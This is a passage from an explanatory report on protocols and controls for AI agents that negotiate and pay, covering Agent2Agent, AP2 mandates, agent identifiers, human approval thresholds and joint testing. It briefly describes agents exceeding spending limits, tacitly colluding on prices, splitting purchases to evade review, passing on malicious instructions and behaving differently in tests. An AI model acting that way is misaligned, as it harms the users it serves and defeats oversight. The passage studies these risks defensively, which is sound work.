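An agent's authority can also change while it negotiates. In another example from the report, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of several days of talks, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the commitment would have prevented the purchase, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel it.

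On the open internet, the company may not know whether the hotel exists. Good reviews are weak evidence, because one agent can register under many names and use each to recommend the others. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent as possibly hostile. A cautious company might let its agent collect offers from unknown agents but not pay them.

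### What Agent2Agent carries

Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 as a common format for messages between agents built by different companies. Each agent publishes a card, a file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must log in. For example, a booking agent can read a hotel agent's card and send it a request over an ordinary web connection. The booking agent can then follow the task until the hotel agent completes it, fails or asks for more information. Messages can contain text, files or structured data.

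Neither agent has to reveal its instructions, memory or reasoning. This makes the protocol acceptable to companies that don't trust each other, but it also means a record of the exchange won't show why either agent agreed. A card is also only a claim, and unless the company has some other way to check it, a fraudster's card can look as good as a hotel's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that a public address for every agent would help scammers choose targets and could let malicious instructions spread from agent to agent.

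### How a signed mandate records permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, can run on top of Agent2Agent and adds digitally signed documents called mandates. Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which states for the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which states for the payment companies what it may spend.

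If the employee won't be available when her agent finds a room, the process works like this:

1. Her agent drafts the conditions, such as the dates, a maximum distance from the conference and a budget of $600.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows her the conditions. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs two "open" mandates. Both include the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them.
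3. The agent finds a room for $560, and the hotel signs a description of the exact booking.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this booking. Each contains a hash of the hotel's document, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment code. The hotel checks the booking against her other conditions.
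6. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If she is available, she approves the final booking herself and needs no open mandates.

Ordinary software has to check every condition, so the conditions must be exact. "Near the venue" has to be written as a distance, and no program can reliably check for "a nice room". According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a seller that isn't sure it can meet a request can require the user to come back and confirm.

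Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says people handling a dispute need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. Mandates provide this information well. In the chair sale, they would have stopped the man's agent from paying 95 dollars when his limit was 70.

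They would not have stopped it from revealing the limit and paying 69, because every signature would be valid and every condition met. They also do not prove that the user understood what she signed. Her agent drafts the conditions, so they may already reflect a misunderstanding when she first sees them, and she can catch it only by reading carefully. The man who received a second identical snowboard in Project Deal might well have approved a mandate for that kind of board.

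AP2 also doesn't cover how companies should resolve disputes or how long they should keep the evidence. It doesn't yet cover agents that pass their mandates to other agents, as a general assistant might do with an agent that specialises in hotels.

### What an agent identifier would add

Unlike a mandate, which covers one task, an identifier would stay with an agent across many tasks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan and colleagues would give one to each running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same program can work for different people. Websites can already recognise an agent by its login, but a login can't connect the agent's activity on different websites or link the agent to helper agents it has started.

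The identifier could link to the person or company legally answerable for the agent, much as a number plate leads to a car's owner. It could also link to certificates about how the agent works, such as whether a person reviews its actions or whether it deletes private information after use. If agents' owners were verified, the employee's company could tell a real hotel from an invented one, and a review system could ignore 50 recommendations that all come from one owner.

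A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

Customers can learn little from even a correct identifier about how agents behave towards one another. Suppose ten hotels near the conference each use a verified agent, and the agents stop undercutting one another at $280 a night. The employee's agent books two nights for $560. Every identity is genuine and the booking is within budget, but she may have paid far more than she would have in a competitive market. A platform that compares prices across hotels could detect the pattern, though similar prices alone wouldn't prove tacit collusion.

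Investigators would need records from all ten hotels. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign the log of its agents' actions, using a shared identity system so the logs can be combined. The signature stops a hotel from quietly changing its log later, but it doesn't prove the log was accurate. The combined record may also be too large for anyone to read, as investigators found after the July 2026 OpenAI incident. Even if the record shows which agent made a mistake, a court may still have to decide whose knowledge counts, as in Quoine v B2C2.

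### Adoption and standards in late 2026

Payment systems are the furthest along. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some cards from two large banks, Commonwealth Bank and Westpac. The seller and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and the payment company Stripe launched similar systems around the same time.

The protocols behind such purchases are still changing. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related system for storing and checking evidence of what a user approved. Two FIDO working groups are turning these contributions into common standards. AP2's documentation still describes version 0.2.

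Governments have less in place. NIST, the US standards agency, began a series of posts on agent identity with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and continued it in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that the US government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies, according to the official Doug Cossa.

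Many other organisations are writing standards for AI. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect in the work of two bodies behind much of the web's technology. Separate standards still have to work together, however, and Reid and colleagues found that no institution has clearly taken on the job of making different vendors' identity systems compatible.

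### Approval thresholds and overloaded reviewers

A valid mandate can authorise a bad deal, so companies may want a person to check some purchases. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic rules for low-risk, easily reversed actions and human approval for expensive, unusual or irreversible ones.

Suppose a company's agent makes 2,000 bookings a week, of which 100 cost more than $1,000. At three minutes each, a person can check those 100 in five hours, while checking all 2,000 would take 100 hours. But if the person reviews only bookings above $1,000 and the agent overpays by $20 on each of the other 1,900, the company loses $38,000 a week without triggering a review. Checking a random 40 of the smaller bookings would take two more hours and would probably reveal the problem. The company should also limit total spending, because an agent could otherwise avoid review by splitting one large purchase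 into several small ones.

Reviewers get worse as the queue grows. They begin to trust the agent's suggestions, approve requests by reflex and may eventually lose the knowledge they need to spot a mistake. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down or add staff. They also recommend testing reviewers by adding deliberate errors to the queue. If reviewers catch only 12 of 20 false bookings, the company knows that its approval step is much less reliable than it seemed. Leaving some bookings entirely to people can help them keep their skills.

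Making purchases easy to cancel would take some pressure off reviewers, but Chan and colleagues point out that it could also make companies and users less careful. They also doubt that the market alone will provide enough controls, since an AI company that earns money from purchases has little reason to help users restrict them.

### Testing agents together

A company that controls all its agents can test them in a closed copy of the real system before release. It can start with a few agents and simple tasks, then add more and see what happens when a message arrives late or a tool returns a false result.

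Under shared rules, a platform can require its members to test their agents together, but the number of trials grows much faster than the membership. Ten firms with one agent each form 45 pairs, so 100 trial negotiations per pair come to 4,500. Fifty such firms form 1,225 pairs and would need 122,500 trials. Testing in pairs still wouldn't show what happens when many agents trade at once.

A firm can instead build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, or use copies of its own agent. This is cheaper but less reliable. Liang and Xu found that results against copies can differ greatly from results against other vendors' models.

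On the open internet, a company can test its agent against hostile opponents, but it can't test every agent it might meet. A stranger's agent may also behave well in a test and badly in a real deal. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its test with only a few competitors, then faces dozens six months later. They list controls and explain why each might help, but they don't measure how many failures any control would prevent.

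### Privacy, business secrets, cost and control

An identifier that followed a person's agent from shop to shop could reveal a great deal about that person. Chan and colleagues warn that it could expose whistleblowers and help attackers find valuable targets. They suggest that an agent's owner can be verified without being publicly named. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, such as a legal claim, much as internet providers do now.

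*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace a suspicious agent to a customer without requiring everyone to register. An investigator places a distinctive marker in content the agent will read, and the company that supplies the agent can then identify the customer. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and markers based on meaning still worked after rewording. The method presumably wouldn't work for an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computer.

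Companies also have secrets to protect, such as how a hotel's agent sets prices, which the hotel won't want competitors to learn. Cryptography can help, for example by letting a buyer prove that it has enough money without showing its bank balance. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But an outside investigator may still need to see an agent's full instructions and reasoning to find out why it accepted a bad deal.

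Small businesses may struggle to pay for signed logs and joint tests. AP2's documentation argues that they would be worse off without a common protocol, because they would have to support a different system for each large company's agents. Identity certificates could be cheap, since Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, already issues free ones to much of the web. But checking that an agent handles private data properly takes far more work than checking who controls a website, which software can do easily.

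The hardest objection to answer is that whoever runs a registry that every shop relies on could exclude competitors or charge high fees. Large companies are already well placed to gain that power. At launch, members from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy chain CVS Health chaired the FIDO Alliance's group on agent authentication, and members from Mastercard and Visa chaired its payments group. These companies have the expertise, but also reasons to favour rules that suit their products.

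Several independent registries would spread this power, but without a central office, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a stolen credential is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

### Risks that no existing body can address

Reid and colleagues identify several problems that no company, and in some cases no voluntary group of companies, can solve:

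- Nobody has the standing to issue and cancel identities for all agents on the open internet.
- No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it isn't clear whether the law would protect one that tried.
- Companies discover many failures internally and don't share what they learn.
- Some harm results from many reasonable actions, none of which was decisive, so the victim has no obvious party to pursue.

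They also found no review system that reliably resists fake identities and no way to monitor the whole population of agents for dangerous concentrations of power.

The identity gap looks the most manageable. FIDO's work could let a hotel verify that an agent acts for a real user, although it can't make every agent carry an identifier. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding could do for agents what Let's Encrypt did for websites, but none has taken this on. Companies might share more about failures if they could report them confidentially, as airlines do.

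An emergency stop across platforms would be harder to organise. In 2010 the pause in E-mini trading didn't protect individual shares, even though those markets had regulators and established exchanges. Online shops have no body that could halt them all.

Harm with no single decisive cause may be the most difficult case, because even better records can't identify one responsible party when there isn't one. If the ten hotels' agents each reacted sensibly to the others' prices, a complete investigation could identify every agent and its owner, but it would still have to attribute the high price to all ten together.
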